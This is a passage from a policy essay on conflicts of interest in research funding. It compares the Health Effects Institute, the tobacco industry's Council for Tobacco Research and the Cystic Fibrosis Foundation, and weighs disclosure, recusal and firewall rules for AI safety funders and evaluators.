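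This takes time and a lot of scientists. By 1986, six years after the institute opened, it had started 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million and completed four. The National Academy criticized the institute's timeliness in 1993. The second committee is probably only part of the reason for the delays, because research on long-term health effects is slow under any system.

### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

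The institute's best-known test involved two studies that others had originally run. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults and found that people in cities with more air pollution died sooner. A much larger study by the American Cancer Society had similar results. The findings gave the EPA a reason to set strict limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

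Such limits would be expensive for companies that burned fossil fuels. The Harvard researchers had promised to keep participants' health data confidential, and critics accused them of "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes aggressive scrutiny from Congress and the EPA. Both sides had a reasonable case, since the participants deserved their privacy but the people who would have to pay for the rules could not check the data behind them.

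The Health Effects Institute dealt with this by having a new team, led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, examine the confidential data. In the *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, the team first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published results. It then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models.

The main estimates barely changed. The table gives each study's death rate at the highest pollution level divided by the rate at the lowest, adjusted for smoking and other personal risks.

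| Study | Original estimate | Reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

An estimate of 1.26 means that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

The second part produced less clear results. The link between pollution and death was weaker among people with more education, and in the cancer society's data sulfur dioxide was also associated with deaths. That made it harder to tell how much of the harm came from fine particles. A team that only wanted to defend the original studies would have had little reason to look for these complications.

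A reanalysis can catch errors in data and calculation, and it can show that a result doesn't depend on one choice of model. But the cancer society's study was observational, so if people in polluted cities differed from people elsewhere in some way that nobody had measured, Krewski's team would have got the same misleading answer as the original study. At least one later critic accepted that Krewski's team had reproduced the cancer society's result, but objected that it had not tried enough other ways of analyzing the data.

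The institute kept working on the question. In 2009 it published a longer follow-up of the cancer society's participants, which confirmed the risks of fine particles. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reported that deaths from heart disease among people exposed to these particles might be much more common than researchers had thought. RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels* (2022) described a later study of 68.5 million older Americans, which found a higher risk of death even at pollution levels below the US limits of the time.

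These results are good evidence that industry money did not soften the conclusions, because car makers almost certainly did not want them. They are weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, which needed a scientific basis for its limits. Several studies that undermined the EPA's rules would be stronger evidence of that independence.

The institute also meets Guston's accountability criterion, because the EPA and the car makers can each withdraw their money. This arrangement works best when the sponsors would welcome opposite errors. If the EPA's leaders came to favor looser limits, both sponsors would prefer findings that the air is safe, and the institute would have to rely on its board and committees to resist them.

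The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) still described joint funding from government and industry in August 2025. But the research plan on the EPA's grant page covers only 2020 to 2025, so government support from 2026 presumably depends on a new agreement, which the institute's forty years of good standing with both sponsors do not guarantee.

The UK's Alignment Project has a similar mix of government and company money, but its funders' interests are less clearly opposed. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may dislike a finding that their models are unsafe almost as much as the companies would.

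### The Council for Tobacco Research

Only the tobacco industry funded the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). The heads of the largest US tobacco companies set it up in 1954 as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Studies had begun to link smoking to lung cancer, and Hill persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

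CTR funded outside scientists and advocated publicly through newsletters, press releases and annual reports about smoking and health. Later it also helped its funders' lawyers find scientists who could testify for the companies.

Officially, scientists were in charge of the grants. CTR promised its grantees "complete scientific freedom", in a statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, and had a Scientific Advisory Board to assess applications. Harmon McAllister, who joined CTR in 1983 and was its scientific director from 1991 to 1999, gives the best description of the process in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He testified that board members rated the applications and that the scientific director, who also sat on the board, used their advice to decide which to fund and how much to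 give.

McAllister was a witness for the tobacco companies and had worked for CTR for over 21 years, so he had reasons to present it favorably, but there is no need to doubt the outline of his account. Many of CTR's grants did go through a board of scientists, and a visitor who saw only that part of the organization might have found it fairly similar to the Health Effects Institute.

### How special projects bypassed the board

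CTR also paid for "special projects", which the board did not screen. The general counsels of six tobacco companies and lawyers from outside firms directed the selection of these projects and commissioned the work for possible use in lawsuits. The judge in the US government's case against the companies made these findings, which SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* quotes.

The lawyers had been reviewing the industry's research program with CTR's staff, and a January 1966 letter to the president of one company shows that they divided it into three categories: "adversary needs" (such as lawsuits and hearings in Congress), "defensive needs" and basic research. A scientist would more likely have sorted the projects by disease or method.

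The companies paid about $18.3 million into the special projects fund between 1966 and October 1990, or roughly $740,000 a year. Almost two thirds came from Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. In return, the companies saw papers and statements before the scientists submitted them to journals or regulators, and had some say in what the scientists published. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organization, then quoted some of these scientists as independent researchers without mentioning who had paid them.

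Lawyers also paid scientists through separate accounts outside CTR and took care to leave few records. At a meeting in January 1978, they told attendees not to discuss the details of one such account in writing and to ask any questions by telephone.

### Lawsuits and the 2006 judgment

Smokers' lawsuits eventually made the special projects public. In 1997, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled on access to 305 documents about them (*173 F.R.D. 358*). The judge repeated an earlier finding that the industry had selected the projects to further its "economic interests". A 1998 legal settlement required CTR to dissolve, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, and it stopped funding research in 1999.

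The US government made a broader complaint when it sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly to fight organized crime. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, concluded that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged. The judge found that the special projects were meant mainly to develop friendly witnesses and support the industry's public statements, and were not meant to improve public knowledge about smoking and disease.

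The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred the companies from recreating CTR's "form or function", but did not apply to CTR itself. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, an appeals court in 2009 upheld the fraud judgment against the companies that had used CTR, but not against CTR or the Tobacco Institute.

### Why the advisory board did not prevent this

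The board could reject a weak application, but it had no power over projects that were never submitted to it. Better scientists on the board or stricter rules on their private interests would not have helped. The companies did not need to interfere with the board because they had another way to pay for the research they wanted.

CTR also had nobody with different interests who could object, because its money came from companies that sold the same product and faced the same lawsuits. At the Health Effects Institute, car makers who wanted to pay for a few studies chosen by their lawyers would have had to hide them from the EPA or get its consent.

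The properly reviewed grants may have made the problem worse, because they gave CTR a scientific reputation that also benefited the lawyers' special projects. The defense in the government's case pointed to CTR-funded publications that linked smoking to disease or addiction. Such publications would show that some grantees were free to report unwelcome results, but not that the special projects were honest. An outsider who judged CTR by the average quality of its research could easily have missed the $740,000 a year that went to those projects.

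The grants that the board did approve carried a subtler risk, which was that the funder would select among honest researchers, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Excellent research on the genetics of lung cancer could benefit a tobacco company by drawing attention away from cigarettes. The advisory board might have correctly judged every such project worthwhile.

AI safety funders have published nothing that suggests a secret program of this kind, and most of them want to reduce risks from AI rather than deny them. The structural problem can still arise without bad intentions. Suppose a fund has an independent panel review its ordinary grants but lets its director spend 5% of the budget on urgent projects. This may be sensible, since a panel can take months. But if the director used that money to support friends or answer critics, donors couldn't learn this from praise for the panel's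 work. They would need a list of every payment and who approved it.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that causes sticky mucus to build up in the lungs and other organs. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a nonprofit that relies on donors, funds more research on the disease than any other organization, according to Mintz, a law firm that has advised it. The foundation has a position in its field similar to the Gates Foundation's in malaria research, but has more roles.

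Besides funding research, the foundation supports and accredits specialist clinics, keeps a registry of patients' health, and has invested in drug companies. These roles complement one another. Clinics supply data to the registry, and the registry shows which clinics get the best results and which patients might suit a trial. A drug company that wants to test a treatment for a rare disease can therefore find suitable patients much faster than it could alone.

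The foundation's leaders also decided which companies to approach. In 1998 they contacted a predecessor of Vertex Pharmaceuticals about developing drugs for the disease, according to Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014). Few companies wanted to take that risk for so few patients, so the foundation paid part of the cost in advance in return for a share of any future sales, an approach known as "venture philanthropy". Medical Xpress reports that it paid the company more than $100 million in total, while Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion* gives $150 million.

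Vertex could sell the drug only after US regulators had examined the clinical trials, so the foundation did not have to be the final judge of whether it worked. A failed trial would also have been hard for either partner to explain away. An AI safety funder that invests in a new alignment method has no comparable regulator to tell it and others whether the method works.

### The medical gains

US regulators approved the first drug from this partnership, Kalydeco, in 2012. It treats the protein defect that causes the disease, whereas earlier medicines mostly treated the symptoms. In the main trial, patients who took Kalydeco could breathe out more air in one second than those on a placebo, a difference of about 10% of the normal value for a healthy person. They also had about half as many serious flare-ups of lung disease.

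At first, only about 4% of patients had a mutation that Kalydeco could treat. Vertex then developed combinations of drugs for more common mutations, and the one approved in 2019 can treat about 90% of patients. Predicted median survival in the US registry rose from the late 30s around 2010 to over 60 in recent years.

The foundation deserves only part of the credit for this. Vertex's scientists developed the drugs, and better care in clinics had been lengthening patients' lives for decades. Another company might have found a similar drug later without the foundation's money. Still, the disease was rare and few companies were working on it. Many more patients would have died if the drugs had been delayed by even a few years, so the investment was very probably a good one.

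### The dispute over the price

In November 2014, the foundation's nonprofit affiliate sold its rights to royalties on Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs. Royalty Pharma, a company that invests in such rights, paid $3.3 billion in cash (Royalty Pharma, 2014). That is 22 times the $150 million that the foundation had reportedly invested. The foundation's president, Robert Beall, called the sale "a transformational moment for people with CF" (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014). The money would pay for new treatments, patient care and research on a cure.

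Kalydeco cost $300,000 or more for a year's treatment. Critics pointed out that a higher price meant higher royalties, as Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014) reported. One critic, Paul Quinton, studied cystic fibrosis at the University of California and had the disease himself. He wanted the foundation to do more to lower the price and was concerned about "the possible appearance of a conflict".

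Beall replied that the foundation had no power to set the price. This was a fair answer to the suggestion that it was responsible for the price, but it did not address the conflict of interest. The patients' most influential organization would normally be the first to complain about a price that patients or their insurers struggled to pay, and this one earned royalties from every sale. It might have kept quiet for a good reason, such as protecting a partnership that could lead to better drugs. Even so, patients lost some of the pressure on the price that an organization without royalties might have applied.

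Other critics thought the foundation could have used its royalties as leverage instead of selling them, according to Fierce Biotech's *Is the CF Foundation's $3.3B royalty windfall good or bad for patients?*. How much leverage it had depends on the royalty rate. If the rate had been 10%, the foundation would have earned $30,000 from a $300,000 treatment. Had it given up the whole royalty, Vertex could have charged $270,000 and kept the same income per treatment. A bigger price cut would have reduced Vertex's own income, and Vertex had no obligation to agree to one.

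The foundation's best chance to limit the price was probably before it signed the original contract. Even then it was in a weak position, because it had approached the company and wanted the drug more than the company did. A strict price limit might have ended the project, but the company might have accepted a milder condition, such as independent arbitration if patients could not get the drug.

### The stake that remained until 2020

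The foundation kept a financial interest in the drugs after the 2014 sale. According to ChemDiv's *Royalty Pharma tops its record-setting $3.3B deal with CF Foundation*, half of the royalties on Vertex's yearly sales above $5.8 billion would go back to the foundation. Vertex would reach that level with about 19,000 patients at $300,000 per patient, or 29,000 at $200,000. The foundation could therefore still gain from a high price, but only if sales grew a great deal.

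Sales were close to that level by November 2020, when Royalty Pharma (2020) agreed to buy the foundation's remaining interest for $575 million and up to $75 million more. After that, a price cut could no longer reduce what the foundation received, except possibly the additional $75 million. But the payments it received in 2014 and 2020 already reflected what investors expected Vertex to charge.

Donors who hold shares in AI companies face a similar problem. Selling the shares removes their interest in the companies' future profits, but it can't change what they said or funded while they were shareholders. A funder that expects to sell in a year also has a reason to avoid bad news until then.

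### The three bodies compared

| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research | Cystic Fibrosis Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | The EPA and vehicle makers | Tobacco companies | Donors, later also royalties |
| Roles | Funding and reviewing research, informing regulators and companies | Funding research, public relations, finding witnesses | Funding research, accrediting clinics, running a registry, investing in drugs |
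| Who chose the research | A committee of scientists | A scientific director with an advisory board; lawyers for special projects | The foundation, for its investments in companies |
| Who checked the results | A separate committee, in public | No separate committee; companies saw special-project papers early | Drug regulators |
| Main pressure | A dispute over costly air pollution limits | Lawsuits over smoking | Criticism of the drug's price |
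| Outcome | Findings confirmed, joint funding still in place in 2025 | Dissolved after a settlement in 1998 | Major medical gains, $3.3 billion from the 2014 sale, an unresolved complaint about the price |

The number of roles each body combined is a poor guide to its results, and its funders' aims mattered more. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation combined the most roles and probably did the most good, partly because information from each role was useful in the others. Its donors wanted a treatment that worked, while the tobacco companies could benefit from inconclusive research.

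The foundation's conflict also differed in kind from the other two. The Health Effects Institute's committees protect the accuracy of research, but nobody in the price dispute had claimed that Kalydeco did not work. A second review committee would not have changed the foundation's interest in the price. To address that interest, the foundation needed a different contract, an earlier sale or an outside organization to speak for patients on prices.

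### Limits of the comparison

Three cases are too few to show how often any arrangement works, and these three are famous for their outcomes. Historians and journalists write more about a trusted institute, a fraud or a $3.3 billion windfall than about a jointly funded body that produces dull research for 20 years and closes. If most bodies with the Health Effects Institute's structure had ended that way, the institute's success would be better evidence of good staff or luck than of good committees.

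The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one safeguard. The Health Effects Institute had separate committees, funders with opposing interests and a regulator who needed the results, while CTR had none of these. To find out how much the second committee contributes, researchers would need to compare organizations with similar funders and subjects, some with such a committee and some without. They could also have new reviewers score studies from both groups without knowing which group each study came from.

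Much of what is known about CTR emerged only because people sued. McAllister testified that CTR's website held copies of well over a million pages of its documents. Few research organizations have had to open their files like this, so a bypass at another one could go unnoticed. The Health Effects Institute publishes far more than most, including its reports and commentaries, but readers don't see its private conversations with sponsors.

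The biggest difference from alignment research is that all three bodies dealt with harms that doctors could measure. Krewski's team could check recorded deaths, and doctors could test the lung function of patients on Kalydeco. Alignment researchers can also measure some things, such as how often a model deceives a user in a test, and an independent team with the same model and data could rerun that test. But the rerun wouldn't show whether the training method will still work on a much more capable model that nobody has built, which is what the funder wants to know.

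## Disclosure and recusal: rules for individuals

Outsiders can rarely check whether an alignment grant or a safety assessment was sound, so they look at who made it. Organizations in the field therefore have rules about their staff's personal ties, and these rules rely mainly on disclosure and recusal.

Disclosure means telling people, such as the public or the colleagues who approve a grant, about an interest so that they can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on the subject, lists three conditions for disclosure to work. The audience must be able to estimate how much the interest has affected the advice, the audience must be able to correct for that effect, and the disclosure must do no harm that the audience leaves uncorrected. Even the first condition is hard to meet. An approver who learns that a grantmaker is an applicant's close friend can't tell whether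 the friendship raised the grantmaker's rating by two points out of ten or not at all.

Recusal removes the person with a conflict of interest from the decision, so nobody has to estimate how biased that person is. It works only if someone else is competent to decide and has no similar conflict, and if the recused person stops arguing for an outcome, including in informal conversations.

### What the written policies require

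Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* summarizes an internal policy for all staff. *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* is a draft that Habryka and others wrote for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose part-time committee makes grants for AI safety and other long-term causes. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, lists actual ties publicly in *Relationship Disclosures* (2013). METR has a policy for its assessments of AI companies.

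| | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund | GiveWell | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties covered | Family, partners, close friends, sources of income, past employers, mentors | Family, partners, housemates, close friends, collaborators | Social, romantic, family and financial ties | Any potential conflict of staff on an assessment |
| Who learns of them | Legal team, managers, approvers | The committee, and often the public if the fund makes the grant | The public | The public, if METR can't resolve the conflict |
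| How the response is chosen | Case by case | From a list of ties | No general rule on the page | By a test of outsiders' trust |
| Status | Online in June 2026 | First draft | Updated May 2025 | Online in November 2026 |

At Coefficient Giving, everyone who investigates or recommends grants keeps a list of relevant ties and updates it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a response, such as disclosing the tie to the people who approve the grant, having an independent reviewer assess the grant, or recusing the grantmaker.

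The wording was firmer in August 2025, when Open Philanthropy wrote that its legal team prepared a "material conflicts" list, which required the grantmaker to take certain steps. The current summary doesn't mention this list, but the practice may be the same, since the summary still refers to "steps required". A new section discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI in 2017, and suggests that they attend as observers instead.

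The Long-Term Future Fund's draft relies more on definitions. Members must recuse themselves if they are a close relative of the applicant or were a romantic partner within the past year. They need only disclose sharing a house with the applicant, a close friendship (roughly four hours a month together), or a joint project that took over 50 hours. They need not mention ordinary friendships. A broader policy, also unfinished at the time, would have barred members from proposing grants to their own employer.

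Some readers disliked this level of detail, which extended to shared drug use, and one thought it would put off conservative donors. Habryka replied that over half of the clearest cases he had seen of conflicts of interest leading to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, which the organizations' vaguer policies had not addressed. That is one person's experience, but a good reason for policies to name such relationships.

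The draft does not fully cover cases where a member dislikes an applicant. It lists past feuds and competing projects only as optional factors to consider. The fund also did not plan to publish conflict statements for rejected applicants, so donors could not see when a member had blocked a rival, although they could see when one had helped a friend.

GiveWell's page describes individual cases, which lets donors judge for themselves how much each one matters. A staff member once rented an apartment from a board member of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has funded. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a GiveWell board member, withdraws from decisions about two charity leaders because they help choose some of Anthropic's directors. In a less comfortable case, in April 2020, GiveWell gave $150,000 to IDinsight, a research organization whose chief executive it had already hired as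 its own managing director. He was still working for IDinsight, and his advice helped shape the decision.

According to the policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR's staff write down the conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less. This test can catch ties that nobody thought to list. But insiders have to guess how an outsider would react, and they may be too used to friendships in their field to notice what would worry one. METR could check their guesses by showing anonymized cases to a few auditors or journalists.

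### The argument against recusal

Several readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft found it too lenient, and one thought close friends and active collaborators of an applicant should always withdraw. Habryka answered that usually only one or two committee members knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to have ties to it. The committee could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant. If the informed member withdrew, the others would have to reject a promising project or rely on that member's judgment. In the second case, their votes would mainly reflect trust in the member who had withdrawn.

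Another reader suggested that a committee member could give up their vote but still provide information. In Habryka's experience, people who withdrew also stopped arguing for the grant, so the committee lost what they knew. He also worried that strict rules would punish applicants for getting to know grantmakers.

These are serious drawbacks for a small part-time committee, where insiders may be both the best informed and the most biased. But disclosure is also a problem for such a committee. If the other members know too little to judge the project, they probably also can't tell how much a friendship has inflated its rating, so they would know about the conflict without being able to correct for it.

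One proposal was for a third party to receive reports of every tie, decide how to respond, and keep a private record. The Australian Public Service does something similar, where an agency head or senior manager decides. Habryka was wary of adding boards whose members had no time to think the cases through. Giving one named person a day to respond would avoid most of that problem.

### The end of default disclosure in 2017

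Open Philanthropy used to disclose its staff's relationships when it wrote publicly about its grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant.

Open Philanthropy explained that it had changed its mind about what was important to share, and that it thought some disclosures had intruded needlessly on the private lives of its staff and the people it funded. Grantmakers still had to disclose relationships internally, to the people who approved grants. Coefficient Giving's current summary also describes only internal disclosure.

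In the discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft, one critic trusted Open Philanthropy significantly less as a result, because any of its decisions might now be unfairly biased. The critic accepted that a funder advising a few wealthy people had less need to publish than one that collects money from the public, since those few could presumably ask for details. This defense is weaker now that Coefficient Giving also recommends projects to many other donors.

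Privacy is a good reason not to disclose a past romantic relationship, particularly since applicants might stay away to avoid the publicity, but a poor reason to keep a board seat or a shareholding secret. A funder could publish the type of tie and its response without naming anyone, for example "close friendship; a second reviewer assessed the grant". In a field this small some readers would guess the names, but donors could see how often such ties occurred and what the funder did about them.

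### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure may also change the behavior of the person who discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others, acting as estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion.

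Estimators judged how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, with the help of an adviser's suggestion. The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and told the estimators so. Advisers in the other two groups earned more if the estimate was too high. The experimenters disclosed this incentive for only one of those two groups, in large bold type under the suggestion.

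| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

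Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Their suggestions rose by $4, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' own estimates grew by less than $2.50, so disclosure left the estimators worse off. The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant, and the fall in their pay was borderline significant.

The coin jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate their value. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with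 a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when it was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less after a disclosure.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations. The first is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. The evidence for this was strong, since participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if it followed a disclosure. The second is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers raise their figures because they expect the audience to discount them. The evidence for this was mixed, since some advisers did so but a smaller group became more restrained, expecting estimators to see through an extreme suggestion.

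People may follow advice more often after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of choosers complied if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation.

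A junior approver could feel the same pressure when a senior grantmaker discloses a friendship with an applicant. In the experiments, the pressure was weaker when choosers learned of the conflict privately from someone else, decided in private, or had time to think. Coefficient Giving makes grantmakers responsible for making sure their approvers know about a conflict. It might be better to have the legal team pass on the information and let approvers respond in writing.

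These experiments involved strangers playing for a few dollars, but a grantmaker has a reputation and a job to lose, and colleagues may catch an exaggeration later. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, but they don't justify keeping conflicts secret.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works much better when people can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) showed this with a game in which advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled and advisees saw only a small corner of it. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising their advice from 29 dots too high to 92 dots too high.

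Sah and Loewenstein then let a new group of advisers choose between earning $5 if the advisee was accurate and $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. The second option created a conflict of interest, and 63% of advisers chose it without disclosure, compared with 33% when they knew the advisee would learn of their choice. With disclosure, average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35% of advisees got the right answer instead of 14%. In a further experiment with 248 advisers, disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%.

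Voluntary disclosure helped almost as much as mandatory disclosure in that experiment, probably because advisees were told when an adviser had declined to disclose. Every adviser who had refused the conflict of interest chose to say so, which made declining to disclose look suspicious. A grant announcement that doesn't mention conflicts of interest would not have this effect.

For AI safety, this suggests publishing the ties that people can avoid, such as shares in a lab, paid consulting and seats on grantees' boards. A grantmaker who knows that her shares will appear beside every grant may decide to sell them. She can't undo an old friendship or a former job, so publishing those would do less to change her behavior. But some avoidable ties are worth keeping. If publicity made grantmakers stop talking to researchers, they would lose much of the knowledge that helps them choose grants well.

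Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to work only when both advisers' interests were disclosed, the bias was obvious and the two opinions arrived together. A funder could easily meet the last condition by giving approvers an independent review at the same time as the grantmaker's recommendation.

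In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar study, Deck and Tracy looked at advisers who had to care about their reputations. They concluded that a disclosure rule can make matters worse and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. This is little help in AI safety, where an applicant who distrusts one large funder may not find another.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas real bias is often unintentional. This objection has less force against Sah and Loewenstein's main result, because the benefit came mostly from advisers refusing the conflict. It applies more directly to grantmaking, because a grantmaker may sincerely overrate a friend's project, in which case the approver has no lie to detect.

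### A committee with two conflicted members

Suppose an interpretability researcher asks a three-person committee for $100,000. One member worked with her for two years and another shares a house with her. The third works on policy and has never met her. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy, the first two would disclose their ties but could still vote.

To compare the options, suppose members score the proposal out of ten and the committee averages the scores. The two friends know the subject and the applicant, so their random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, but each adds 1.5 points out of friendship. The third member adds no bonus but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. For an outside expert who knows the subject but not the applicant, the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If these errors are independent, the typical error of the average score is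 √(bias² + variance).

With disclosure only, the bias is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1 and the variance is (1² + 1² + 2²)/9 = 0.67. The typical error is therefore √1.67, or 1.29 points.

| Rule | Who scores | Bias | Typical error | Knowledge lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure only | All three members | 1 | 1.29 | None |
| Recusal | The third member | 0 | 2.00 | Of the subject and the applicant |
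| Recusal and one outside expert | The third member and the expert | 0 | 1.25 | Of the applicant |
| Recusal and two outside experts | The third member and both experts | 0 | 0.97 | Of the applicant |

Recusal alone gives the least accurate score here, and it leaves one person to make the decision. Adding one outside expert makes the score about as accurate as disclosure does, without the bias toward friends. The committee still loses what the two friends know about the applicant, such as whether she finishes projects and how she responds when an experiment fails. The friends could put these facts in a short note without giving a rating. The outside expert needs payment and a few days, and the committee has to check that the expert isn't the applicant's competitor.

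The ranking depends on the size of the bonus. If the third member knew exactly how much the friends had added and corrected for it, the typical error under disclosure would fall to 0.82, the lowest of all. But if disclosure led the friends to double their bonus, as it roughly doubled the exaggeration about the coin jars, the error would rise to 2.16, and recusal would be better. Disclosure and recusal are equally accurate at a bonus of about 2.7 points.

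For a $5,000 travel grant, disclosure would probably be enough, because the money lost on a bad grant would be worth little more than the time an outside expert would spend reviewing it. A $100,000 grant justifies using an outside expert. The committee should choose its rule before it reads the application. Otherwise, two members who like the project could decide that their own ties are harmless.

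### Interests that belong to the organization

The same remedies work poorly if the committee's employer has its own interpretability team. The third member then also works for a competitor of the applicant, so full recusal would leave nobody on the committee. With disclosure, the applicant would know about the funder's conflict of interest, but the conflict would remain.

Written policies can define conflicts of interest in a way that leaves out the organization's own interests. Coefficient Giving, for example, defines a conflict of interest as one between "an individual's private interests" and that person's duties. A grantmaker who favored a project because its success would vindicate the funder's earlier grants might therefore have nothing to disclose on her annual list.

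Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in an organization that Apollo Research is evaluating to stay out of that evaluation. Apollo Research also generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and won't take separate grants or investments from those companies. These limits are sensible, but Apollo Research may still want the next contract, and recusing one employee can't remove that incentive.

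METR has a similar problem because it needs the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was unusually open about the effects, though METR stood by its conclusions. METR had let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

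This disclosure helps readers because they now know to ask what a less dependent evaluator might have added. But they can't learn the answer from it, and METR still needs access as much as before.

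## Separation, outside review and plural funding: rules for organizations

An organization that itself has a conflict of interest can change how it divides its work, who reviews its decisions, or where its money comes from. Most of these changes make it harder for the best-informed people to help with decisions.

### Firewalls and separate bodies

A firewall is a rule that stops people or information from passing between two parts of one organization. In an organization that both funds and does research, it mainly prevents unequal access to information, because in-house researchers can't use an applicant's unpublished idea if they never see the application. It does less to prevent impaired objectivity, because both sides still have the same director, who may care more about the in-house program.

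A firewall between an organization's grantmakers and its researchers doesn't stop all information from passing between them. Colleagues talk over lunch, and a director who reads reports from both sides may pass on an idea without remembering where it came from. A complete firewall would also cut grantmakers off from the people who know most about how experiments fail.

A one-way firewall would keep more of that knowledge. Researchers could teach grantmakers about methods in general, but would not see applications. Grantmakers could still reveal an applicant's idea by asking researchers specific questions. For example, a grantmaker who asks whether one could detect deception by comparing a model's answers in two languages has disclosed much of the idea. Grantmakers could more safely put such questions to an outsider who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

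Full separation puts the functions in different bodies with their own leaders and budgets, so the funder has no research team to favor. It works less well if the bodies share a donor or board members, or if staff who move between them take along what they learned from applications. It is also expensive in a small field, because each body needs its own experts.

### The 2003 settlement with investment banks

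The best evidence on separation comes from Wall Street investment banks, which earn fees by helping companies sell shares and bonds and by advising them on mergers. The banks' analysts tell investors whether to buy those companies' shares. In the 1990s, banks commonly paid analysts more if their research helped win deals.

In 2002, after internet share prices collapsed, new industry rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted contact between analysts and bankers at all investment banks. Ten large banks then agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement in 2003, which included $1.435 billion in penalties, and two more joined in 2004. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the reforms required banks to physically separate their research and investment banking departments and barred bankers from influencing the research budget, evaluating analysts or helping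 decide their pay.

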